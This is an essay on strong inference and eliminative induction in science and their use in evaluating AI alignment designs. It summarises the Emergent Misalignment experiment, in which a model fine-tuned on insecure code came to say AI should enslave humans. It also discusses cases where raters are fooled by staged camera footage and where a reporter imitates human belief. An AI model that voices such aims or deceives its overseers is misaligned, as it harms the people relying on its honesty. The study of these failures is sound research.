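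There is also some experimental evidence against the method. *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?* (McDonald, 1992) reviews an experiment in which people tested a false hypothesis, some with strong tests and others with simple ones. Those who ran strong tests were much less likely to discover the truth or come close to it. One laboratory task is weak evidence about how research groups should work over several years, but the result counts against Platt's claim that no other method is faster.

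Many scientists praise the procedure without using it. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* reports that, in a random sample of 100 studies in those fields, 21 tested two hypotheses and only eight tested more than two.

According to *Comparing theories of consciousness*, Jewett's version of strong inference, Strong Inference Plus, adds an exploratory phase and a pilot phase. It begins with the exploratory phase, in which scientists generate hypotheses. This addresses a gap in Platt's account, because Platt tells scientists to devise alternatives but says little about where to find them. In the pilot phase, scientists find out whether the planned experiment has enough statistical power, meaning a good enough chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. An experiment with low power can make a true hypothesis look false, so the pilot phase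 helps scientists avoid wrongly excluding it.

The biologist Douglas Fudge defends Platt's paper mainly for its value in teaching. He gives it to every new member of his laboratory and says it showed him how disproving hypotheses can build knowledge. He accepts that strong inference assumes that a question has an answer and that the answer is one of a handful of reasonable explanations. He has expanded the procedure into six steps for his students: observe, question, hypothesise, predict, test, and analyse. Students have to derive a prediction from the hypothesis before they design an experiment, and then ask whether the hypothesis could still be true if the prediction turned out false. If it could, the test is probably not worth running.

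Fudge defends strong inference against the charge that it is out of date in an age of large data-gathering projects. Nobody needed it to sequence the human genome, Fudge says, but the data will contain puzzling patterns that need explaining. Similarly, alignment researchers can record a model's behaviour on thousands of prompts without a hypothesis, but they need one to explain why the model behaved as it did.

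Davis (2006) defends Platt more modestly in *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, concluding that Platt wrote an inspirational tract, not a formal method, and that both his critics and his followers took it too seriously. *Comparing theories of consciousness* similarly treats strong inference as one important tool among several. These replies abandon Platt's claim to have found the fastest route to knowledge but leave intact his practical advice, which is useful whenever the rivals are few and make different predictions.

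### Twenty questions with nature

Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, doubted that answers to separate questions would add up to a science of the mind. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973), he commented on a set of psychology papers that he considered excellent. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were using to explain them, such as whether the mind processes items one after another or all at once. He thought another thirty years of such work might produce a hundred more phenomena and forty more questions, and he could not see how they would combine.

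Newell's example was an experiment in which people hear different items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers on whether this happens because switching attention between ears takes time. Then a new paper explained the effect by how long each item has to stay in memory. Newell predicted that this paper would not settle the matter either.

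One reason he gave was that people can do the same task by different methods, depending on their goals and on small details of the task, so a critic can always suggest a method the experimenter had not considered. The other was that psychologists connected their experiments loosely, carrying forward only a short verbal summary of each result. The halving calculation assumes that an answered question stays answered and that each new question divides the same list. If experimenters are unknowingly asking about different methods, their answers may not narrow the list.

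Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the experimental task. They could study everything involved in one complex task, such as chess. Or they could write a single program that carries out many different tasks, so that an explanation invented for one experiment would have to work in the others. His argument still allows for crucial experiments, as long as somebody has a theory detailed enough to connect their results.

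Newell told experimenters never to average over different methods. His warning applies well to language models, which can produce the same answer in several ways. A model's average score on a safety test may combine cases in which it recognised a dangerous request with cases in which it refused because of a particular word. An experiment that relied on this average could then rule out an explanation that is right for half the cases.

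### Explanations as the rivals in alignment

Platt's crucial experiments require exclusivity, the assumption that at most one candidate is right. The three hypotheses about DNA satisfy this assumption because they give incompatible descriptions of the same molecules. Alignment designs usually don't satisfy it, because more than one could work. Suppose researchers plant harmful plans among ordinary ones, and raters using iterated amplification catch every harmful plan. This result supports amplification but doesn't rule out imitative generalisation, which might have done just as well.

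Researchers can make a comparison between two designs exclusive by asking which catches more of the planted plans, since at most one can win. The result helps someone who has to choose between the two today. But it is not a crucial experiment of whether either design works, because the winner may still be unsafe and the loser may be safe.

Strong inference fits better when researchers have several explanations of why a design failed. In the hijacked-camera case, showing people the winning video tests whether the rating model mispredicted their ratings or the video fooled them. Either way, the developers learn that one kind of repair will not solve the problem.

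Strong inference also applies to rival hypotheses about what a model has learned in training. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, an honest reporter and one that imitates human belief give the same answers in training. To separate them, developers need a case in which they know the truth and an ordinary viewer would get it wrong. They could remove the diamond and play the camera a recording in which it is still there. If the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, it is not imitating an ordinary viewer. It might still be imitating the developers, who know about the trick, so they would have to devise another test with more specific hypotheses.

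A failure can have several causes, so two explanations of it can both be true. For example, the rating model could be inaccurate and the raters could also be easy to fool. Researchers can often solve this problem by making a stronger claim, such as that one cause is enough to produce the failure by itself. An experiment refutes that claim if it supplies that cause without the others and the failure does not occur.

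### An experiment on insecure code

An experiment on a model trained to write insecure code follows this pattern closely. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI systems should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

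This surprising result has at least four possible explanations:

- Any further training on code weakens the model's earlier safety training.
- Flawed code is enough by itself to make the model misaligned more broadly.
- The training works like a jailbreak, making the model more willing to comply with harmful requests.
- The model learns from the situation in the examples, in which an assistant gives harmful code to someone who did not ask for it.

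Betley and colleagues trained comparison models to distinguish between the rival explanations. They trained one on examples of secure code. They trained another on the same insecure code as in the original experiment, but the users in these examples requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. They trained a third, jailbroken model on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

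The models trained on secure code did not become misaligned on the eight questions, which counts against the idea that any training on code causes misalignment. The models trained on flawed code that users had requested did not become misaligned either. The assistant's code in their training examples was the same as in the insecure-code models' examples, so flawed code cannot be enough by itself, at least in this model and with this amount of training. The jailbroken models complied with harmful requests much more often than the insecure-code models but did not show the same pattern of misaligned answers, so the explanation based on jailbreaking also fails.

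The researchers could answer Platt's question by naming the hypothesis they had disproved most cleanly, that learning to write flawed code is sufficient for the broader misalignment. The explanation based on the situation survived, but it is still vague. The model may have learned to act like a malicious assistant, or something narrower about ignoring users' interests. The eight questions also produced different rates of misaligned answers, so the 20 per cent average may combine several kinds of behaviour, as Newell would have suspected.

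Training on requested flaws may instead have made the model misaligned only in conversations that resemble its training examples, so that the eight questions did not reveal it. Researchers could test this by mentioning a security class before asking the same questions. If the misaligned answers appeared, the requests in the training examples would have hidden the problem without preventing it. If they did not, a developer planning to delete all the flawed code from the training data would have a reason to look first at what users had asked for in those examples.

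## Eliminative induction and whether the list is complete

In the insecure-code experiment, researchers found evidence against three of four explanations. That is a good reason to believe the fourth only if the right explanation was among the four, since a wrong explanation can also survive by being harder to refute than the others.

In eliminative induction, people construct a set of possibilities, then use evidence to eliminate members of it. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, argues that the first step is harder to justify and that none of the method's defenders has justified it. That step assumes the set is exhaustive, meaning that it contains the right answer.

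### Where the list comes from

Philosophers who defend eliminative induction disagree about who supplies the list of possibilities and how complete it must be. Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, compares the method to a detective story in which the detective clears the suspects one at a time. An eliminative argument needs premises that define a universe of possibilities and premises that eliminate some of those possibilities.

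Norton's simplest example uses ravens. Someone who sees a hundred black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black relies on a general rule for extrapolating from instances, and it is very hard to find out how reliable that rule is. Suppose instead that, for biological reasons, all ravens must be the same colour. Then the possibilities are that all ravens are black, all are white, or all are some other colour, and a single black raven eliminates every possibility except the first.

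The inference is still risky, but the risk now comes from a premise about biology that a zoologist can investigate. Norton describes this as replacing rule-bound risk with assumption-bound risk. Arguments about designs can be changed in a similar way. "This design has survived five years of attack, so it is probably safe" depends on a rule that nobody knows how to check. "A design of this type can fail in only seven ways, and this one avoids all seven" depends on an assumption that a critic can challenge by looking for an eighth way.

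In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that the scientific community supplies the list. Scientists inherit beliefs about what kind of answer is possible, and these leave only a few live rivals. They then eliminate the rivals that people can defend only by giving up too much elsewhere. In a mature science, the inherited beliefs have survived a lot of testing. Alignment research is young and has few settled beliefs about what a working design must look like, so Kitcher's account gives weaker support to the last design left unbroken.

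John Earman, a philosopher of physics, treats the list as unfinished in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). As McCoy explains, Earman counts exploring and classifying the possibilities as part of elimination, along with running experiments. On his account, if only one design remains unbroken, that result is provisional, because someone may later add another design to the list.

### How Einstein reached his field equations

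General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. Its field equations specify how much curvature a given distribution of matter and energy produces. *Eliminative Induction as a Method of Discovery* (Norton, 1995) examines how Einstein found these equations among a "chaos of possibilities".

Norton's reconstruction, which McCoy reproduces, starts with a universe of equations that set some measure of gravitation proportional to *T*, which describes the density and flow of energy and momentum. That measure must be built from the metric *g*, which fixes distances and times. The philosopher Jon Dorling adds that Einstein wanted equations resembling those of Newtonian gravity, with no derivatives higher than the second and second derivatives appearing only linearly.

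Three principles then eliminate candidates:

1. General covariance requires the equations to take the same form in every coordinate system. Together with Dorling's restriction, this leaves only equations of the form *a* Ric + *b* *Rg* + Λ*g* = *T*. Here Ric and *R* are measures of curvature calculated from the metric, and *a*, *b* and Λ are constants.
2. Conservation of energy and momentum requires the divergence of *T* to be zero, so the left side must have zero divergence for every possible metric. The divergence of Ric is half the gradient of *R*, which makes the divergence of the left side (*a*/2 + *b*) times that gradient. It always vanishes only if *b* = −*a*/2.
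3. In weak gravity and at low speeds, the equations must agree with Newton's theory. Empty space must then be able to be flat, which requires Λ = 0. The measured strength of gravity fixes *a* at *c*⁴/8π*G*, where *c* is the speed of light and *G* is Newton's gravitational constant.

The only survivor is Ric − ½*Rg* = (8π*G*/*c*⁴)*T*.

Each principle removes infinitely many candidates at once, including equations that nobody has written down. Norton holds that the principles came from experience, with the possible exception of general covariance. If so, the evidence favored one equation over the others, and Einstein had more than a guess that happened to fit.

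However, eliminating Λ was too strict. The success of Newton's theory in the solar system shows only that Λ is too small to notice there. Einstein restored it in 1917 and later dropped it. Cosmologists now use a small positive Λ to describe the accelerating expansion of the universe, so step 3 eliminated the equation that is standard today.

Einstein had gone further wrong in an earlier attempt, the "Entwurf" (German for "outline") theory, which he published with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in 1913. According to *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, he presented the conservation requirement as a general method for finding unique field equations and used it to derive the theory's equations. These were unique but wrong, partly because he mistakenly expected space to stay flat in a weak, unchanging gravitational field, which counted against the right equations.

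Einstein came to believe he could have avoided the error by looking for the mathematically simplest laws. He thought that neglecting simplicity had delayed the theory by three years and nearly made him lose priority for the equations (Norton 2000, *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*).

Einstein's arguments in 1913 and 1915 each left exactly one theory. So having only one design left does not show that the requirements used to eliminate the others were right. Suppose researchers reject every design that adds more than a tenth to the cost of a system, because they think developers would pay no more. If developers would in fact pay double, the last design may remain only because a mistaken estimate eliminated better ones.

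### Excluding theories nobody has written down

General relativity became the dominant theory of gravity partly because few physicists looked for alternatives. When they began to look seriously, they found what Earman called a "zoo" of rival theories. He concluded that physicists of earlier decades had not been justified in giving Einstein's theory a high probability. He proposed a "theory of theories" that classifies possible theories by their general properties, so that an experiment can eliminate whole classes.

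Physicists already had a good example in the parametrized post-Newtonian framework, which Kenneth Nordtvedt and Clifford Will developed around 1970. It covers metric theories of gravity, in which matter and light respond to gravity only through a metric. In the weak gravity and slow motion of the solar system, the predictions of these theories have nearly the same mathematical form but differ in the values of ten numbers. One of them, γ, measures how much a given mass curves space. Another, β, measures how far gravitational fields depart from simply adding together. In general relativity, γ and β are both 1 and the other eight are zero.

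Each observation limits some combination of these numbers. For example, a ray of starlight that grazes the Sun bends by ½(1 + γ) × 1.75 arcseconds. The most precise measurement of γ came from radio signals that passed near the Sun on their way between the Earth and the Cassini spacecraft. In 2003 Bruno Bertotti, Luciano Iess and Paolo Tortora reported that γ − 1 = (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵. This excludes every metric theory in which γ differs from 1 by much more than a few parts in 100,000, including theories nobody has thought of.

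Brans–Dicke theory is a family with infinitely many members, one for each value of an adjustable constant ω. In this theory γ = (1 + ω)/(2 + ω), so 1 − γ = 1/(2 + ω). Allowing two standard errors, the Cassini result permits 1 − γ to be at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so ω must be greater than about 40,000. Infinitely many values remain, but for all of them the theory's predictions in the solar system are nearly the same as general relativity's, so physicists have learned a lot about gravity without reducing the list to one.

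Even so, the framework has limits. Nathan Rosen's bimetric theory can match all ten of general relativity's values, so astronomers had to exclude it by observing how the orbit of a pair of neutron stars shrinks. The framework does not cover non-metric theories. McCoy objects more generally that a classification of theories needs justifying as much as a list does. Anyone who stipulates that every theory of gravity must have certain properties still has to justify that stipulation.

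Alignment researchers could try something similar by describing designs with quantities that affect their safety. One candidate is how much a system's training score changes when the outcome changes but everything the raters see stays the same. In Christiano's human-feedback design this quantity is zero, because plans with identical videos get identical scores. The problem in his staged-video story could therefore arise in any design where the quantity is zero, including designs nobody has proposed.

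The comparison fails at the next step. Physicists can measure the value of γ in nature, but alignment researchers would have to work out by argument what value a safe design needs. A design with a suitable value could still fail for another reason.

### When evidence only disfavours a candidate

Einstein's argument is deductive, so a candidate that violates one of the principles is ruled out as long as that principle is true. Most evidence only makes a candidate less likely. Modus tollens has no valid counterpart for probabilities. If *O* is improbable given *H*, and *O* happens, it doesn't follow that *H* is probably false.

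Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argues in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008) that this inference is invalid. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin 20 times, every possible sequence of heads and tails has a chance of one in 1,048,576. A rule that rejects any hypothesis giving the result a chance below one in a million would therefore reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, whatever the sequence. Sober proposes comparing hypotheses instead, since evidence favours whichever one makes the result more probable, even if both make it very improbable.

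This objection doesn't apply to the claim that a design is safe in every possible circumstance, because one failure story is enough to contradict it. The objection does apply to claims about rates. Suppose developers say that a system misbehaves in fewer than one in a million conversations, and a tester reports misbehavior in the tenth. That report would be very surprising if the developers were right, but how strongly it counts against them depends on the other explanations, such as that the system misbehaves often or that the tester misread the output.

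Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, raises a different problem for thresholds. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. Someone who rejects any claim with a probability below 1 per cent has to reject the claim that ticket 1 will win, and the same claim about every other ticket, even though they know that one ticket will win. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because for any threshold above zero the same problem arises in a lottery with enough tickets.

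The same rule would eliminate all of a thousand equally likely hypotheses before any evidence came in. Removing one hypothesis at a time and sharing its probability among the rest would leave 100 hypotheses at 1 per cent each, but which 100 remained would depend entirely on the order of removal. If a researcher discards unpromising designs in this way, a design's survival is little evidence that it is better than the ones discarded.

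According to McCoy, James Hawthorne sees Bayesian updating as elimination by degrees, without thresholds, because the false rivals of a true hypothesis lose probability as evidence accumulates. In Bayesian updating, people multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted the evidence, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. A hypothesis that contradicts the evidence drops to zero at once.

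Suppose explanation *A* predicts that a model will misbehave on 80 per cent of certain prompts, and explanation *B* predicts 50 per cent. The model misbehaves on 16 out of 20. The probability of *B* relative to *A* changes by a factor of:

(0.5/0.8)¹⁶ × (0.5/0.2)⁴ ≈ 0.021

If the two started equally probable, *B* now has a probability of about 2 per cent. If the next 20 prompts give the same result, it falls to about one in 2,200, and nobody has to decide at what point *B* counts as eliminated.

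But *A* ends up with almost all the probability only because researchers divided all of it between *A* and *B* at the start. If an unlisted explanation *C* also predicts 80 per cent, the evidence supports *C* as strongly as *A*. Researchers can reserve some probability for "something else", but they can't calculate how probable 16 out of 20 would be if "something else" were true. McCoy adds that if people allow every logical possibility onto the list, they can't infer anything beyond the evidence itself.

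Patrick Forber draws a more drastic conclusion in *Reconceiving Eliminative Inference* (2011). He proposes that elimination should only select which candidates scientists test, and that the tests should then show which of them the evidence supports. A wrong elimination then does less damage, since scientists can bring the candidate back. On this view, the last unbroken design should be tested next, but its survival is no extra reason to think it safe. This fits Christiano's plan fairly well, since his next step with a surviving design is to implement it.

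### Error control in the POPPER system

A threshold would be less arbitrary if researchers knew how often it would mislead them. Huang, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present POPPER (named after the philosopher), a system that sets its threshold on this basis. A user supplies a hypothesis in ordinary language, for example that a certain gene influences a trait. One AI agent designs a test of some consequence of the hypothesis, and another runs it on the available data.

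Each test produces a *p*-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis here is roughly that the user's hypothesis is false. The system converts the *p*-value into an *e*-value, a score that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and multiplies the scores from successive tests. One standard conversion, *e* = 1/(2√*p*), turns *p*-values of 0.01 and 0.04 into scores of 5 and 2.5, whose product is 12.5.

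The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the system accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α. For an error rate of 10 per cent, the product has to reach 10. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the running product ever reaches 10 is at most 10 per cent, however long the agents keep testing. This is an advantage over ordinary *p*-values, which become misleading if people stop testing as soon as they like the result.

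Error control gives the threshold a principled meaning by limiting how often the system accepts a false hypothesis, but eliminative induction needs a threshold for rejecting hypotheses. A product that stays below 10 doesn't eliminate the hypothesis, because the tests may have been too weak to detect a real effect. The user also has to choose α, and a rate that suits a screening study in biology could be far too high for a system that might do irreversible harm.

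The guarantee also requires that whenever the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of each separate test is true too. This condition matters even more for alignment. Suppose developers want to establish that a design is safe, so the main null hypothesis is that it is unsafe. They compare the system with an ordinary one on a thousand tasks and find that it misbehaves less. But an unsafe system can also misbehave less on those tasks and fail elsewhere, so the condition does not hold. The product could then repeatedly exceed 10 for unsafe designs.

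### The best of a bad lot

Even perfect elimination would not show that the list included the right candidate. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to believing the best available explanation of the evidence because it may be the best of a bad lot. However well we choose among the available theories, all of them may be false. He also believed that many theories nobody had formulated would explain the evidence at least as well as the current ones.

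Kyle Stanford tried to support this worry with history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, separates several claims within his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Eliminating all but one theory is a reliable way to find the truth only if scientists have good reason to think that they have considered all the plausible ones.
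2. When past scientists used elimination to study fundamental and remote parts of nature, they repeatedly failed to think of plausible alternatives.
3. Present scientists are in a similar position.
4. So there are probably plausible alternatives to today's fundamental theories that nobody has thought of.
5. So people should not believe those theories merely because they have survived elimination.

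Stanford is concerned with plausible alternatives that scientists failed to consider, not far-fetched ones such as a demon that deceives everyone. He argues that those in his examples were plausible because later scientists accepted them. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused those of their offspring, and did not consider that the same hereditary material might cause both. Francis Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others present. August Weismann did not conceive of specialised cells each keeping a full copy of the organism's hereditary information.

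Several critics attack the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith point out that Stanford's evidence mostly concerns individual scientists, whereas a community can think of things that any one member would miss. Fairly soon, other scientists found the alternatives that Darwin, Galton and Weismann had overlooked, and many more people work in science now.

Ruhmkorff adds that being bad at noticing alternatives doesn't show that any remain, just as being unable to spot tigers reliably doesn't show that there are always tigers nearby. He also thinks Stanford's sample is biased because it consists of theories that scientists later replaced. A replacement is usually new, so each case was almost certain to include an alternative that nobody had thought of before. The theories of heredity also succeeded one another as accounts of the same phenomena, so at most one of them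 could be right by present standards.

Stanford's cases fit two views of how many plausible theories a field has. On the view Ruhmkorff calls Plenitude, scientists will probably never run out of plausible alternatives, however many they discover. On the view he calls Scarcity, each field has relatively few. Four failed theories of heredity would leave scientists close to the truth if only five were plausible, but would barely narrow the search if five thousand were. Either view would lead one to expect the same historical record, so the record can't be used to choose between them. Ruhmkorff admits that this does not vindicate current theories, since their supporters still need some reason to think that no serious alternative is missing.

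In *Inductions, Red Herrings, and the Best Explanation for the Mixed Record of Science* (2010), P. D. Magnus accepts that unconceived alternatives help explain why science goes wrong when it does, but denies that they justify doubting most of science. He thinks we have to judge each field separately, which seems right for alignment too. We have more reason to think we have listed every way to sort five numbers than every way to control a system more capable than its developers.

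Norton (2021), in *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, argues that if two theories disagree about the facts, some possible observation must be able to decide between them. An unconceived theory might turn out to be better supported than the current favourite, but that does not show that several incompatible theories could remain equally well supported by all the evidence. This gives some support to the view that a mature science could settle on one theory. It is much less help to someone who has to act before then, because Norton allows that today's favourite may not be the best supported theory.

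One of Norton's own examples shows how this can happen. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Irregularities in Uranus's orbit had led them to Neptune, so they looked for more unseen matter. They considered an undiscovered planet called Vulcan, a slight flattening of the Sun and a cloud of matter around it. Another proposal was to change the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law, which worked for Mercury but fitted the other planets badly. By the time Einstein explained the shift in November 1915, all these candidates had failed.

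Astronomers learned that their list was missing something because every candidate on it failed. They were lucky to find this out. If the evidence against the cloud had arrived twenty years later, the cloud would have been the only candidate left, and eliminative induction would have supported believing in it.

A last unbroken design could be in the same position as that cloud. Suppose researchers have listed thirty designs and broken twenty-nine. The argument that one of the thirty must work, so the survivor does, fails if the only working designs are ones nobody has thought of. Unconceived designs undermine this argument without counting against the survivor itself, since more than one design can work. There may still be good arguments for the survivor, but they would have to rest on more than the other twenty-nine failures.

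### McCoy's dilemma

Norton advises reducing the risk of an incomplete list by making the list very large, using premises so weak that few people would dispute them. His best example concerns the light and heat that a perfectly absorbing body gives off when warm. In 1900 Max Planck derived a formula for this radiation that fitted new measurements. His derivation required energy to come in separate steps of 0, *hν*, 2*hν* and so on, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a constant. Physicists could still hope that some other theory would fit the measurements with energy that varied continuously.

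In 1911 and 1912, as Norton recounts, Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré showed that this hope was misplaced. They assumed little more than that the radiation consists of a great many parts that exchange energy in equilibrium, and that its total energy is finite. From this they proved that there must be a gap just above zero energy. James Jeans had tried to avoid such a gap by denying that the radiation was in equilibrium, but he could not reconcile this idea with both the measured radiation and the known behaviour of electric charges. He eventually became a major supporter of quantum theory.

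McCoy objects that we can't judge a list by its size alone. A list of every logical possibility is certain to contain the truth, but the evidence can't narrow it far enough to be useful. A shorter list lets people reach a conclusion but may leave out the right answer. Norton gives no principled way to find the right size. Dorling suggested that the assumptions behind a list can come from an earlier round of elimination, but each earlier round also needed a list.

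McCoy therefore poses a dilemma for defenders of eliminative induction. If the method is to produce knowledge, they need epistemic grounds for the list, meaning reasons to think it contains the truth. If their grounds are only heuristic, meaning that the list is a sensible place to start, then the conclusion is also heuristic, and it can justify pursuing a theory but not believing it. McCoy reads Norton and Dorling as often offering heuristic grounds and then drawing conclusions that need epistemic ones.

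This may be harsh on the radiation case, where physicists attacked the assumptions behind the list and failed to find a way around them, but it is a fair warning about alignment designs. Researchers usually list published proposals that seem promising. Those are good heuristic grounds for choosing candidates, and they justify spending the next year on the only design left unbroken, but not putting it in charge of a power grid.

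### Failing to find alternatives

McCoy thinks people can sometimes escape the dilemma with evidence about the search itself. If children hunt thoroughly for Easter eggs in a small garden and find none, there are probably few or none left. *The No Alternatives Argument*, by Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger (2015), applies this reasoning to theories. It proves that under certain conditions, failing to find an alternative to a theory raises the theory's probability. The main conditions are that when a theory has more alternatives, scientists are more likely to find one and the theory is less likely to be right.

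A small example shows how the argument works and how much it depends on the starting assumptions. Suppose exactly one theory of some phenomenon is true. There is an even chance that the known theory has no rivals and an even chance that it has nine, in which case all ten theories are equally likely. The known theory then has a probability of:

½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10 = 55 per cent

Now scientists search for rivals and find none. If nine rivals existed, the scientists would have had an even chance of missing them all. The probability that there are no rivals therefore rises from one half to two thirds, and the probability of the known theory rises to 70 per cent. If the chance of missing all nine were 95 per cent, the probability of the known theory would rise only to about 56 per cent.

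The starting point matters just as much. For someone who initially sees only a 1 per cent chance that there are no rivals, the more effective of those two searches raises the probability of the known theory from 10.9 to 11.8 per cent. That person is close to Plenitude, and the argument gives them little reason to change their mind. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger's theorem shows that the probability rises, but the size of the rise depends on judgements about how many theories there might be and how good scientists are at finding them.

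A search may also fail because scientists didn't look hard enough or because the problem is too difficult for them. McCoy replies that these possibilities weaken the evidence but don't make it worthless, and that people have to compare the explanations case by case. The history of gravity is a reason for caution, since physicists once knew of almost no alternatives to general relativity mainly because few had looked.

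Alignment has had at least one organised search, the Alignment Research Center's contest on latent knowledge. The entries were similar, which is some evidence that few approaches are easy to find. But the entrants all worked from the centre's description of the problem, which may have led them in the same directions. A search by people who had never read that description would be a better test.

Even a perfect search would support a design less than it would support a theory. In the example above, one theory had to be true, so removing possible rivals made the known one more probable. But alignment designs could all fail. If researchers proved that they had found every possible design and broken all but one, they would still need a separate reason to think that at least one design works before concluding that the last one does.

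## How searching for a design differs from searching for a true hypothesis

### A working design may not exist

Either all ravens are black or at least one is not, so one of these two hypotheses must be true. But "design *A* works" and "design *B* works" can both be false, and so can the same claim about every other design that anyone could build. To guarantee that a list of such claims includes a true one, a researcher has to add "no design works". Showing that *A* fails then leaves open both that *B* works and that no design does.

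For example, people spent about two thousand years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Mathematicians kept finding mistakes in the proposed constructions, and in 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining such proposals. Finding those mistakes had brought nobody nearer to a method, because none exists, as Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837. Starting from a length of 1, a compass and ruler can produce only lengths that can be calculated with the four operations of arithmetic and square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees requires a length *x* for which *x*³ − 3*x* − 1 = 0, and no solution of that equation can be calculated that way.

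Trisecting an arbitrary angle is impossible with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but Archimedes showed how to do it with a ruler that has two marks on it. Christiano hopes for something similar if his own search for a design fails. He thinks an explanation of why no design meets the worst-case standard could reveal which extra assumptions about the world any working approach would need.

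In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano guessed that he had a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding an alignment strategy that appears to meet his worst-case standard. This differs from the chance that a working design exists, because a design might behave safely in every situation developers meet and still have a plausible failure story. A design might also fail despite having no known failure story.

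Christiano defends the upper figure with a "soup of optimistic intuitions". Ten years earlier he would have given a much lower number, and he felt he had made a lot of progress since. He argues that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. He also points out that modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and work well at large scale, so alignment might rely on them too. Finally, he strongly feels that people who knew what they were doing could avoid such an extreme failure.

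These reasons give the estimate limited support. The reason about mathematics suggests that researchers will get an answer, but the answer could be that no design works. The progress Christiano describes includes coming to see imitative generalisation as a plausible approach, but the same post contains a failure story for its most obvious versions. He writes that it would be crazy to be confident on the basis of such intuitions, and he names feasibility as one of his biggest concerns about his method. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights are coming, in which case only empirical work would matter.

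### Looking for a design that is good enough

At most one of the three hypotheses about DNA could be right, but any number of designs might work. Having several that work can shorten the search a great deal. If only one of a thousand designs works, someone who tries them in random order will need about 500 tries on average to find it. If twenty work, finding the first will take about 48 tries on average.

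Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, used the term satisficing for a search that stops at the first option that is good enough. In *Organizations* (1958), he and James March compared it to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, rather than for the sharpest needle. A satisficer compares each option with a standard, not with the other options, so the search can end without examining the rest of the haystack. A design that doesn't work still fails that standard even if every other candidate has been eliminated.

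The standard for a satisfactory design can change during the search, though. Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people tend to raise their standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find, which tends to guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. Lowering the standard is sensible for someone buying a house, who has to live somewhere. But researchers who have broken thirty designs may be tempted to settle for one that is safe only on the tasks they have tested. That design would meet the lowered standard without removing the danger that the original one was meant to exclude.

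Lowering the standard can be reasonable. Christiano describes his own standard as much higher than the one most alignment methods have to meet, and a design that fails it might still be good enough in the actual world. Someone who lowers the standard can at least say which failure stories they are now ignoring and why they don't expect them to happen.

### Lists that keep changing

An infinite space of designs need not cause much trouble for elimination. For example, developers can spend any share of their budget on human ratings, which gives them infinitely many options. If they learn that spending less than a tenth produces useless ratings, they can rule out infinitely many options at once.

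An open-ended space is harder to search because its future members depend on concepts that nobody on the project has yet. For example, the machinery for retracting an aircraft's wheels used to leak. According to the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty*, the solution in 1940 was the O-ring, a rubber ring that sits in a groove in a metal housing. Niels Christensen, an independent inventor, had perfected it while working on car brakes and patented it in 1937, but he could not interest manufacturers until the United States began building large numbers of aircraft for the Second World War. A designer who listed every known way to seal the machinery in 1935 would have left out the O-ring.

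Counterexamples remain valid when the space of designs grows like this, but researchers can't say what share of the space they have ruled out. This is another reason to look for arguments that cover whole families of designs.

People searching for a design sometimes revise the test of success as well as the list of candidates. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), a paper about social policy, called such problems "wicked" and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of science. A chess player trying to force checkmate in five moves knows exactly what would count as success, but city officials trying to reduce street crime do not. People who blame unemployment for the crime and people who blame policing are in effect working on different problems, and they may also disagree about which outcomes are fair.

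Several of the properties Rittel and Webber list make elimination difficult. Planners can't prove that they have considered every solution. They have no rule for when to stop, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience, or decide that a plan is good enough. Their solutions are better or worse, not true or false. And they can't build a motorway just to see how it works, because it changes people's lives even if the city later removes it. Rittel and Webber themselves contrast planning with science as Popper describes it. Scientists aren't blamed for proposing a hypothesis that is later refuted, but planners are responsible for what their proposals do to people.

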